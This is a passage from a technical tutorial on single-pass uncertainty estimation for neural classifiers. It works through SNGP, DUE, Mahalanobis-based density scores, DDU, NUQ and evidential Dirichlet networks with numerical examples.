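For example, suppose a layer has two features and a prior variance of 10 instead of 1, so the precision starts at 0.1 in each direction. There are 220 training examples, all with features (1, 0) and a logit of 3, which is a probability of 0.953. Each adds 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.045 to the precision in the first direction, and together they raise it to about 10. The precision in the second direction stays at 0.1. The variance is then about 0.1 for a new input with features (1, 0) and 10 for one with features (0, 1).

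The factor p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.25 for an example with a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 for one with a probability of 0.99, so one ambiguous example reduces the variance about as much as 25 clear ones. Networks often become almost certain about their training examples, so the variance near a large, clean cluster can stay higher than the cluster's size would suggest.

Liu and colleagues compute the precision in a single pass through the data, during the last epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The complete training procedure, with spectral normalization as the previous section describes it, is:

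1. Draw R and b and freeze them. Set the precision to the identity matrix.
2. For each minibatch, update the hidden weights and β by gradient descent, then apply spectral normalization to the hidden weights.
3. In the last epoch, also add p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ to the precision for every example i in the minibatch.
4. After the last minibatch, invert the precision once to get Σ̂.

Strictly, the hidden layers should stay frozen during the last epoch, because the formula assumes fixed features. Liu and colleagues found that not freezing them made no significant difference, probably because the hidden states barely change by then. For large datasets such as ImageNet, they replace the sum in step 3 with a moving average that keeps 0.999 of the old precision at each minibatch. Averaging instead of summing makes the variance much larger, so σ needs a different value.

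In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues also set the penalty on β to zero and start the precision at 0.001 times the identity, although the derivation uses 1 for both. The resulting variance is safer to read as a distance score on an arbitrary scale than as the posterior variance of the stated model.

### From variance to probability

The classifier must finally combine the logit and its variance into one probability. The exact answer is the average of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), over all logits g that the Gaussian allows. This integral has no closed form, but the sigmoid looks very much like the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, for which the average does have one. Matching the slopes of the two curves at zero gives a scaling factor of π/8 and the mean-field approximation:

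adjusted logit = logit / √(1 + (π/8) · var)

With a logit of 3 and a variance of 0.1, the denominator is 1.02, the adjusted logit is 2.94 and the probability is 0.95, which matches the unadjusted probability to two decimals. With a variance of 10, the denominator is 2.22, the adjusted logit is 1.35 and the probability is 0.79. In the two-feature illustration, features (1, 0) and (0, 1) get these two probabilities, respectively, if both weights in β̂ equal 3. The penalty on β would normally shrink the second weight towards zero, because that weight doesn't help fit any training example, and this would lower the second probability further.

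Prediction for a new input therefore consists of five steps:

1. Run the input through the hidden layers to get h.
2. Compute the features φ = √(2σ²/D) · cos(Rh + b).
3. Compute the logit, φᵀβ̂.
4. Compute the variance, φᵀΣ̂φ.
5. Divide the logit by √(1 + (π/8) · var) and apply the sigmoid, or the softmax if there are more than two classes.

The adjustment cannot change the sign of a binary logit, so it changes the confidence but never the predicted class. It also cannot bring the probability to exactly 0.5 at any finite variance. An input far from the training data gets a probability near 0.5 only if its logit is also close to zero.

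Instead of using the formula, one can draw several sets of logits from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each and average the results. The draws involve only the last layer, so the method is still single-pass. Liu and colleagues used ten draws in 2020 and the formula in 2022, and found that the two perform similarly.

### More than two classes

With K classes and D features, the layer has a weight vector β_k for each class. The weights of different classes are correlated in the posterior, so a full covariance matrix has KD rows and columns. For 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, that is about 10¹² entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

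In 2020, Liu and colleagues ignored the correlations between classes and kept one matrix per class:

Σ̂_k⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ p̂ᵢₖ(1 − p̂ᵢₖ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

This reduces the 4 terabytes to 4 gigabytes. The 2022 version needs only 4 megabytes because it uses a single matrix for all classes, replacing p̂ᵢₖ with the highest class probability p̂ᵢ*. Liu and colleagues call the result an upper bound on the per-class covariances, but the algebra gives a lower bound. The highest probability always has the largest factor, so the shared matrix has the most precision and the least variance. In the cat, dog and bird example, the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 give factors of 0.09, 0.065 and 0.029. For 100 such examples with a single feature equal to 1, the per-class variances are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.26, and the shared variance is 0.10.

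Tuning σ can make up for a variance that is too small overall, but it can't restore the differences in variance between classes. With one shared variance, step 5 divides all of an input's logits by the same number. This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, so the order of the classes doesn't change.

### Time, memory and settings

Computing the variance accounts for most of the extra work at prediction time. It takes about D² multiplications for D features, or about a million for 1,024 features. The table shows how long several methods took when Liu and colleagues timed them in 2020, in milliseconds per image for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100, and per sentence for BERT.

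| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.9 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| SNGP | 6.3 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| DUQ | 8.7 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 27.1 | 46.8 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 84.5 |

SNGP predicts five to six times as fast as an ensemble of ten, but takes 33% to 67% longer than an ordinary network, so the claim in the 2020 paper's introduction that it keeps the latency of a single network is overstated. Some of the extra time probably comes from the software, since a network with spectral normalization alone took 5.2 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, even though prediction could use the stored, already normalized weights. Training also takes longer, as the CIFAR runs needed 250 epochs at a lower learning rate instead of the usual 200.

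Only two of SNGP's settings usually need tuning. One is the bound c on the spectral norm, and the other is σ.

| Setting | Value in the experiments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound c | 0.95 to 10 | Trades accuracy against preservation of distance |
| Kernel amplitude σ | 0.001 to 20 | Sets the size of the variance, and so the calibration |
| Number of features D | 1,024, or 2,048 for BERT | Little, between 512 and 2,048 |
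| Length scale | 2.0 | Little, since the hidden layers adapt to it |

The best σ was 20 for CIFAR-10, 7.5 for CIFAR-100, 1 for ImageNet and 0.001 for a task with bacterial DNA sequences. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing σ on held-out data from the training domain, because a large network fits its training data too closely to give a reliable estimate. σ matters much more for calibration than for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because multiplying every variance by a constant does not change the order of the variances.

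In 2020, Liu and colleagues rescaled each hidden state to a standard size before computing the features. This could affect detection because it removes most of the information in the hidden state's magnitude, and Pearce and colleagues argued that foreign images tend to have smaller hidden states. In later tests, Liu and colleagues found that the step had little effect on the model's performance.

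### Two variants

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), which Van Amersfoort and other co-authors published in 2021, also combines distance-preserving hidden layers with a Gaussian process. Instead of random features, it summarizes the training data with a small number M of inducing points, which are locations in the hidden space that training can move. The variance of a logit is

var(x) = k(x, x) − k_Mᵀ K_M⁻¹ (K_M − S) K_M⁻¹ k_M

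Here K_M contains the covariances among the inducing points, k_M contains those between x and each inducing point, and S, learned during training, is the remaining uncertainty about the logits at the inducing points. The matrix to invert has M rows instead of one per training example. An input far from every inducing point has k_M close to zero, so its variance is close to the prior value k(x, x).

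DUE avoids the ripple that cosine features cause, but its quality depends on where its inducing points lie. When Liu and colleagues fitted an inducing-point Gaussian process in their one-dimensional test, its prediction did not return to zero in the gap between the two groups of data. They present this as an illustration, not proof that random features are better. They also consider such models too computationally demanding for tasks with very many classes.

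Heteroscedastic SNGP adds a model of label noise. "Heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies from input to input. The logit becomes

g(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ + ε(x), with ε(x) ~ N(0, noise variance at x)

and the network predicts the noise variance from the hidden state. The variance of the first term is epistemic and that of the second aleatoric. A binary logit of 3 has an adjusted probability of 0.79 whether its last-layer variance is 10 and its noise variance 0.1 or the other way round, so only the separate variances show which kind dominates. The predicted noise variance comes from an ordinary trained layer, though, and nothing makes it reliable far from the training data.

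### What the last layer leaves out

SNGP averages over many possible values of β but uses only one set of hidden weights. With the features fixed, the model is a linear classifier whose loss has a single minimum in β. A Gaussian around that minimum is therefore a reasonable approximation to the distribution over β, and it becomes more accurate as the data grow. Using a single set of features is an approximation that matters more.

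Suppose two SNGP networks start from different random weights, and one learns to recognize cats by shape and the other by fur. Both classify the training images perfectly, because the two cues always agree there. Given a hairless cat, the first network produces a hidden state in the middle of its cat cluster, with a logit of 3 and a variance of 0.1. The second produces one in the middle of another cluster, with a logit of −3 and the same variance. Both variances are low because the input is not far from the training data in either hidden space. Each network is 95% confident in its answer, and only comparing the two shows that the training data are consistent with both answers.

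In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg write that the main limitation of DUQ, DUE and SNGP is that they do not represent "multi-modal" epistemic uncertainty, which arises when several distinct solutions fit the data. They also cite a 2022 warning by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such estimates depends on architecture and training choices.

Whether a last-layer posterior is enough therefore depends on the task. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* argued that it can be enough to prevent unlimited confidence far from the data, even with an ordinary dense layer. In the earlier example, the cat–dog logit of the hidden state (2, 1, 0) is 2.5. If the output weights for this comparison have a posterior variance of 1 each, the logit's variance is 2² + 1² = 5. Multiplying the hidden state by t multiplies the logit by t and the variance by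 t², so the adjusted probability levels off at 0.86 as t grows, instead of approaching 1. However, a dense layer's variance is a poor measure of distance from the data. It is zero at the origin of the hidden space even if no training example lies nearby, in which case SNGP's variance would be high.

In the two-moons test, the ensemble of ordinary networks stayed confident far from the data. Ensembling can also be combined with SNGP by training several SNGP networks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of ten SNGP networks had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.099 for one SNGP network and 0.092 for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. The SNGP ensemble needs ten forward passes per image.

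## How are density scores fitted to a network after training?

DUQ and SNGP replace the output layer, so anyone who wants their uncertainty estimates has to train a network with the new layer. A density score works with an ordinary trained classifier. It collects the hidden states of the training examples, fits a probability distribution to them, and scores a new input by how unlikely its hidden state is under that distribution. (Posterior Networks, an evidential method, instead learn the density while the classifier trains.)

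### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the hidden states of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Every class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ̂, which describes how far hidden states spread around their class mean in each direction:

μ_c = average of zᵢ over the N_c training examples of class c

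Σ̂ = average of (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ over all N training examples, with c the class of example i

The squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new hidden state z from class c, and the uncertainty score, are

MD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (z − μ_c), and u(z) = min over c of MD_c(z)

Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.25. The cat class has its mean at (0, 0) and the dog class at (6, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the cat mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, because 2 is one standard deviation along the first coordinate and four along the second. The dog mean is further from both points, with squared Mahalanobis distances of 4 and 25, so the scores are 1 and 16.

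Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by their link to softmax. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given z has exactly the form of a softmax layer. A softmax layer doesn't imply Gaussian classes, since other distributions lead to the same form, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the hidden states "might" be Gaussian. The term zᵀΣ̂⁻¹z appears in the distance to every class, so it cancels out of the softmax probabilities but remains in the score. In the example, the points (2, 0) and (2, 2) both have a cat probability of 0.82, but their scores are 1 and 17.

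To check the density, Lee and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax layer's accuracy on three datasets. This is weak support, because accuracy depends only on the differences between an image's distances to the class means, while detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on how large those distances are.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as unfamiliar inputs, the score had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for softmax confidence. Two additions raised it to 99.1%. The first shifts the input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance. This takes a backward pass and another forward pass, so the method is no longer single-pass. The second combines scores from several layers, with weights tuned on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the same unfamiliar source as the test. When Lee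 and colleagues tuned on artificially perturbed images instead, the AUROC was 95.5%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on perturbed images lowered the AUROC from 98.4% to 84.4%.

### Subtracting the background

The Mahalanobis score sums contributions from every direction of the hidden space, but most directions may not help identify unfamiliar inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with simulated hidden states of 1,024 coordinates. In the first coordinate, two classes have means of −1 and 1, and unfamiliar inputs have means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 coordinates have the same distribution for all inputs, and the standard deviation is 0.25 in every coordinate.

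An unfamiliar input is eight standard deviations from the nearest class along the first coordinate, which adds 64 to its squared distance. The other coordinates add about 1,023, with a standard deviation of 45, so their random variation often hides the extra 64. The squared distance had an AUROC of 83%, although the first coordinate alone separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) removes the shared part:

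RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD₀(z), and u(z) = min over c of RMD_c(z)

MD₀ is the distance to a background Gaussian, which Ren and colleagues fit to all the training data without using the labels. In the 1,023 uninformative coordinates, the background has nearly the same mean and variance as each class, so the contributions cancel. The remaining score averages about 0 for familiar inputs and 56 for unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC rose to 100%.

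Real hidden states showed a similar pattern. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, the hidden states of CIFAR-10 images differed from those of CIFAR-100 images mainly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. RMD raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 74.9% to 81.0%, though softmax confidence reached 80.1%.

The correction can also remove useful information. In the cat and dog example, with equally large classes, the background has its mean at (3, 0) and variances of 13 and 0.25. The point (0, 2) has an MD₀ of 16.7 and an RMD of −0.7, while (2, 0) has an RMD of 0.9. This reverses the order of the uncorrected distances, because both classes have the same mean and spread in the second coordinate and RMD ignores deviations there. RMD can therefore miss an input that is unusual in a way unrelated to the classes.

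RMD helped most when the network had not learned the classes. With a vision transformer trained on other images, it raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 from 67.2% to 79.9%. After further training on CIFAR-100, plain MD reached 94.4% and RMD 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that this training removes most of the uninformative directions.

MD can also depend on when training stops. When Ren and colleagues trained a network on bacterial DNA, MD's AUROC fell from 66% at step 50,000 to 53% at step 500,000, even though test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. RMD's AUROC levelled off and finished at 69%.

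### DDU: two scores for two kinds of uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, combine a density score with the ordinary softmax output. DDU, as they call the method, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization on the usual loss.
2. Run the training data through it once. For each class, compute the mean and covariance of the hidden states, and the class's share q(y) of the examples. This is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA).
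3. For a new input, compute the density q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y). A low density means high epistemic uncertainty, and the prediction cannot be trusted.
4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Mukhoti and colleagues give each class its own covariance and sum over the classes instead of taking the nearest. They also constrain the network's hidden layers, and suggest that Lee and colleagues may have needed additions to their method because they left those layers unconstrained.

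The Gaussians could supply class probabilities as well, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against this. The logarithm of the joint density splits into two parts:

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z)

GDA chooses the means and covariances that maximize the average of log q(y | z) + log q(z). The first term is the objective for a classifier, and the second is the objective for a density model. Unless the Gaussians fit the data exactly, the means and covariances that are best for the sum are generally not best for either term alone.

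For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number and two equally common classes form clusters at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. If 4% of the labels are wrong, the correct class has a probability of 0.96 at each cluster's centre. The wrong labels pull the fitted class means in to −2.76 and 2.76 and raise the variance to 2.38. GDA then gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 at −3, so the label noise almost disappears from its predictions. A softmax layer trained on the same data would give about 0.96 at both centres. GDA also overestimates the density halfway between the clusters by a factor of twelve.

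Softmax entropy cannot measure epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of five networks that disagree about a cat, each one looks certain on its own. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same total entropy under an ensemble, at least one member network gives the input with more epistemic uncertainty a lower softmax entropy than the other.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether softmax entropy can identify ambiguous inputs and density can identify unfamiliar ones. They used handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. In a residual network with spectral normalization, softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but varied widely on clothing. The density separated clothing from digits but did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older architectures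 without residual connections, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped, which Mukhoti and colleagues attribute to feature collapse.

### NUQ: asking the neighbours

NUQ (nonparametric uncertainty quantification) drops the assumption that classes are Gaussian. Kotelevskii and colleagues, who introduced it in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, estimate the probability of class c from the labels of nearby training examples:

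p̂(c | z) = Σᵢ K(z, zᵢ) · [yᵢ = c] / Σᵢ K(z, zᵢ)

The kernel K is a weight that shrinks with distance, usually Gaussian, and the bracket is 1 if example i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. If the neighbours are two cats with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a dog with a weight of 0.1, the estimate for "cat" is 0.9.

The uncertainty scores come from a bound on the probability of a wrong prediction. Even the best possible classifier sometimes errs where classes overlap, and this part is aleatoric. The rest is the cost of using an estimate, which for two classes is at most twice the gap between p̂ and the true probability. With enough data, the gap is approximately Gaussian with variance

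τ² = C · p̂(1 − p̂) / (N · p̂(z))

where p̂ without an argument is the estimated probability of one class, p̂(z) is the density of training examples around z, and C is a constant set by the kernel and its width. Since the average size of a Gaussian error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, the scores are

aleatoric = 1 − max over c of p̂(c | z), and epistemic = 2√(2/π) · τ

Suppose the kernel covers the equivalent of 100 training examples and p̂ is 0.9. Then τ is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, the aleatoric score is 0.10 and the epistemic score is 0.05. If the density is 100 times lower, τ is 0.3 and the epistemic score rises to 0.48, while the aleatoric score stays at 0.10.

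The bound assumes that the relation between hidden states and labels is the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This assumption is much milder than the adversarial one behind SNGP. The formula fails when all the neighbours belong to one class, because p̂(1 − p̂) is then zero and so is the epistemic score, however far away those neighbours are. Smoothing the label estimates so that no class gets exactly zero avoids this.

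NUQ's scores describe the kernel classifier, not the network. On CIFAR-100, the two agreed on 97.5% of predictions and disagreed mostly where the aleatoric score was high. Kotelevskii and colleagues choose the kernel width that gives the best cross-validated accuracy. They sum over only the nearest neighbours, and found that about 20 were enough.

### Which hidden states to use

Most density scores use the last hidden layer. In tests by Kotelevskii and colleagues, DDU separated CIFAR-100 from SVHN slightly better with that layer than with the logits (AUROC of 89.6% versus 88.2%), but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected unfamiliar images better than the last one. Early convolutional layers produce a value for every channel at every position, so Lee and colleagues averaged each channel over positions,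 which reduces a layer with 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid from 8,192 numbers to 512. Methods for generated text can also fit a density to the states of individual tokens.

The choice of reference data also matters. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) rate MD, RMD and robust density estimation (a variant less sensitive to outliers) as needing little compute, but note that all three need access to training data.

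### How much data the covariance needs

A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. With too few examples, the estimate is poor, and inverting it magnifies the errors. The table shows expected results for Gaussian data with 512 features and a true variance of 1 in every direction.

| Training examples | Average squared distance of new familiar inputs, relative to the true value | Range of estimated variances |
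|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| 5,000 | 1.11 | 0.46 to 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 0.08 to 2.94 |
| 600 | 6.90 | 0.006 to 3.70 |
| 500 | No inverse exists | – |

The average squared distance of the training examples stays at 512 in all these cases where an inverse exists, so a threshold set on training data would flag far too many new inputs. Held-out examples give a fairer threshold.

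CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images but only 500 per class. A shared covariance can use all 50,000, whereas DDU fits a separate covariance to each class's 500 images. These separate covariances cannot be inverted without a correction if the hidden state has more than 500 dimensions.

The usual correction is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ̂_λ = (1 − λ) Σ̂ + λ v I

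Here v is the average variance across features, which is 2.125 in the cat example, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the squared distances of (2, 0) and (0, 2) change from 1 and 16 to 1.05 and 9.1. With λ = 1, both are 1.9, and the score is ordinary distance on a different scale. It is reasonable to choose λ using the likelihood of held-out data from the training domain, since this requires no unfamiliar examples. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that a different covariance adjustment improved both MD and RMD on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

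The stable way to compute the squared distance is to factor the covariance as Σ̂ = LLᵀ with L lower triangular (the Cholesky decomposition), solve Lu = z − μ_c for u, and take the squared length of u. This avoids computing the inverse explicitly. With variances of 4 and 0.25, L has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so the point (0, 2) gives u = (0, 4) and a squared distance of 16, as before. DDU also adds up densities, and it should do this with logarithms because a squared distance of 2,000 corresponds to a factor of e^(−1,000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

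A feature that is always zero on the training data makes the covariance matrix singular, however many examples there are. Dropping such features or using a pseudoinverse, which has the same effect, would leave the score unchanged when an unfamiliar input activates one of them. Shrinkage keeps these features and gives them a large weight.

### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with many dimensions, familiar inputs should nearly all lie at a similar distance from their own class mean. With 512 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance should average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so almost all inputs should fall between 416 and 608. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examined several image transformers. In models where the Mahalanobis score works badly, such as SwinV2-B, it found that the lengths of the hidden states varied much more than a Gaussian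 allows. In ViT-augreg, where the score works very well, the lengths were roughly as expected.

The proposed remedy divides every hidden state by its length before fitting the means and covariance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that this removes the score's dependence on length and adds no settings to tune. Like SNGP's rescaling of hidden states, it also discards any information in the length.

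A single Gaussian fails in a different way when a class has several clusters. If the two clusters at −10 and 10 from the earlier distance example are both cats, each with a variance of 1, the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 101. A point at 0, in the empty gap, gets a squared distance of 0, while the cats get about 1. Normalizing lengths doesn't fix this, but a kernel density would be almost zero in the gap.

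Kotelevskii and colleagues suspect that ImageNet has this kind of structure, because its hidden states looked much less regular than those of CIFAR-100 in two-dimensional plots. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, NUQ did better with one Gaussian per class as its density (89.7%) than with a Gaussian kernel (84.4%). On ImageNet, they preferred the kernel. With it, NUQ reached an AUROC of 99.5% on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, compared with 80.1% for DDU. On images from classes outside ImageNet, NUQ reached 82.4% and DDU 74.1%. Lack of data may also have hurt DDU, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class and the ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 features.

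The kernel needs far more storage. Keeping 2,048 four-byte numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes, compared with 25 megabytes for a thousand class means and one shared covariance. It does not have to be slow, though. Kotelevskii and colleagues computed the uncertainties for all their ImageNet test sets in about five minutes on a CPU.

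## How does an evidential network predict its own uncertainty?

Evidential methods build uncertainty into the classifier's own output by making that output a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet. A density score instead comes from a separate model added to a finished classifier.

### The Dirichlet distribution

A classifier's probabilities for K classes are a list p = (p₁, …, p_K). With three classes, the possible lists form a triangle, whose corners are the certain predictions and whose centre is the even guess. The Dirichlet distribution gives every point of the triangle a density:

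Dir(p; α) = [Γ(S) / Πₖ Γ(αₖ)] · Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1), with S = Σₖ αₖ

Each class has one positive parameter αₖ. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers, and the bracket makes the total probability equal to one. The mean and variance of each probability are

p̂ₖ = αₖ / S and var(pₖ) = p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1)

The ratios between the parameters therefore set the prediction, and their sum S, the concentration, sets how tightly the density gathers around it.

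The Dirichlet is also easy to update. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) shows that after Nₖ observations of each class k, the parameters become αₖ + Nₖ. Suppose several people label the same blurry photograph as cat, dog or bird. The parameters start at (1, 1, 1), which gives every point of the triangle the same density. Nine votes for each animal would change them to (10, 10, 10), while 27 votes for "cat" would instead change them to (28, 1, 1).

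A classifier cannot count votes like this, because a training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. The network has to predict the parameters from the input, so the quality of its uncertainty estimate depends on how well training makes these predicted counts meaningful.

### Concentration as evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, take their reading of the parameters from subjective logic. This theory divides an opinion into a belief in each option and a remainder that stands for "I do not know". If eₖ ≥ 0 is the evidence for class k, then αₖ = eₖ + 1 and

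bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S

The beliefs bₖ and the remainder u, called the vacuity, add up to one. The vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes, a belief of 0.8 in one class and zero in the others. The vacuity is then 0.2, so S is 10/0.2 = 50 and the class has 0.8 × 50 = 40 units of evidence.

The added 1 is a convention. In *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026), it is the product of a base rate of 1/K for each class and a prior strength of K, both taken from subjective logic. Chun and colleagues cite two earlier studies that got better results by relaxing or removing this prior. Under the convention, the evidence needed to reach a given vacuity also grows with the number of classes. A vacuity of 0.1 takes 27 units of evidence with three classes and 9,000 with a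 thousand.

### Scores from a Dirichlet

The table shows three scores for the blurry photograph's possible parameters, using natural logarithms.

| Parameters | Mean prediction | Vacuity | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.033 | −2.27 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.028 | −4.80 |

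A softmax layer would give the same output for (1, 1, 1), which means that nothing is known about the photograph, and (10, 10, 10), which means that the photograph is known to be ambiguous. Vacuity differs between these two, but it is the same for (10, 10, 10) and (28, 1, 1) because it measures only the amount of evidence, not which classes the evidence supports.

Mutual information is the epistemic part of the entropy split used for ensembles, with the probability lists that the Dirichlet generates in place of the networks. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, derive a closed formula, so no sampling is necessary:

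I = −Σₖ p̂ₖ [ln p̂ₖ − ψ(αₖ + 1) + ψ(S + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. For Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1), the mean prediction has an entropy of 1.099, and the lists of probabilities drawn from the distribution have an average entropy of 0.833. The difference is 0.265.

Differential entropy measures how spread out the density itself is:

h = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(S) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1)[ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S)]

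Differential entropy can be negative because a density can exceed 1, and it is highest for the flat Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales note that it also picks up some aleatoric uncertainty. For example, it is −2.27 for (10, 10, 10) and −4.80 for (28, 1, 1), although both have a vacuity of 0.10. Vacuity and differential entropy can therefore rank two inputs in opposite orders. The parameters (12, 1, 1) have a higher vacuity than (10, 10, 10), at 0.21, but a lower differential entropy, at −3.29.

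### Training a network to produce evidence

The network that Sensoy and colleagues train differs from an ordinary classifier only in its output layer and its loss. For each training example, with yₖ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the recipe is:

1. Compute the logits, turn them into evidence with ReLU, and add 1 to get the parameters αₖ.
2. Compute the expected squared error under the Dirichlet, Σₖ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)].
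3. Set the correct class's parameter to 1 and leave the others unchanged, which gives α̃. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between Dir(α̃) and the flat Dirichlet.
4. Multiply the divergence by λ = min(1, t/10), where t is the number of the current epoch, add it to the squared error, and update the weights by gradient descent.

The divergence in step 3 has a closed formula, where S̃ is the sum of the α̃ₖ:

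KL = ln[Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) Πₖ Γ(α̃ₖ))] + Σₖ (α̃ₖ − 1)[ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(S̃)]

The activation function in step 1 strongly affects the scores. With ReLU, the logits 3, 0.5 and −0.5 from the earlier cat example become (4, 1.5, 1), for a vacuity of 0.46. With the exponential function, they become (21.1, 2.6, 1.6), for a vacuity of 0.12. Training adapts the logits to the activation, but neither function ties the evidence to an actual number of examples. With ReLU, if every logit is negative, the evidence and its gradient are both zero, so the network cannot learn from that example. Chun and colleagues avoid this by using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive.

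Step 2 could instead use the expected cross-entropy, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), where α_y is the correct class's parameter. It could also use −ln p̂_y, the ordinary cross-entropy of the mean prediction. Sensoy and colleagues tried both and found that they produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results than the squared error. They chose the squared error because of these experiments and left the theoretical explanation to later work.

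The KL penalty addresses a weakness in the squared error. The table lists both terms for the three cases and for a fourth, in which the photograph shows a dog but nearly all the evidence is for "cat".

| Parameters | Label | Expected squared error | KL penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | cat | 0.833 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 10) | cat | 0.688 | 2.20 |
| (28, 1, 1) | cat | 0.011 | 0 |
| (28, 1, 1) | dog | 1.811 | 4.11 |

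Raising the Dirichlet parameters from (1, 1, 1) to (10, 10, 10) lowers the squared error even though the prediction stays the same. The drop comes entirely from the second term, p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1), which is the variance of the Dirichlet. The loss therefore rewards more evidence even when the prediction doesn't improve. The penalty removes this reward for evidence that supports wrong classes and doesn't apply to evidence for the correct class. Sensoy and colleagues raise λ gradually because a full penalty from the start could push examples that the network misclassifies early on to the flat Dirichlet before it can learn them.

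The penalty also discourages evidence for ambiguous inputs. Suppose photographs like the blurry one are split evenly among the three labels. The parameters (10, 10, 10) would describe them well, but whatever the label, the evidence for the other two classes counts as wrong, and the total loss is 2.89 at λ = 1. The flat Dirichlet has a loss of 0.83. The network therefore gets a lower loss by assigning no evidence to a kind of photograph it has seen many times.

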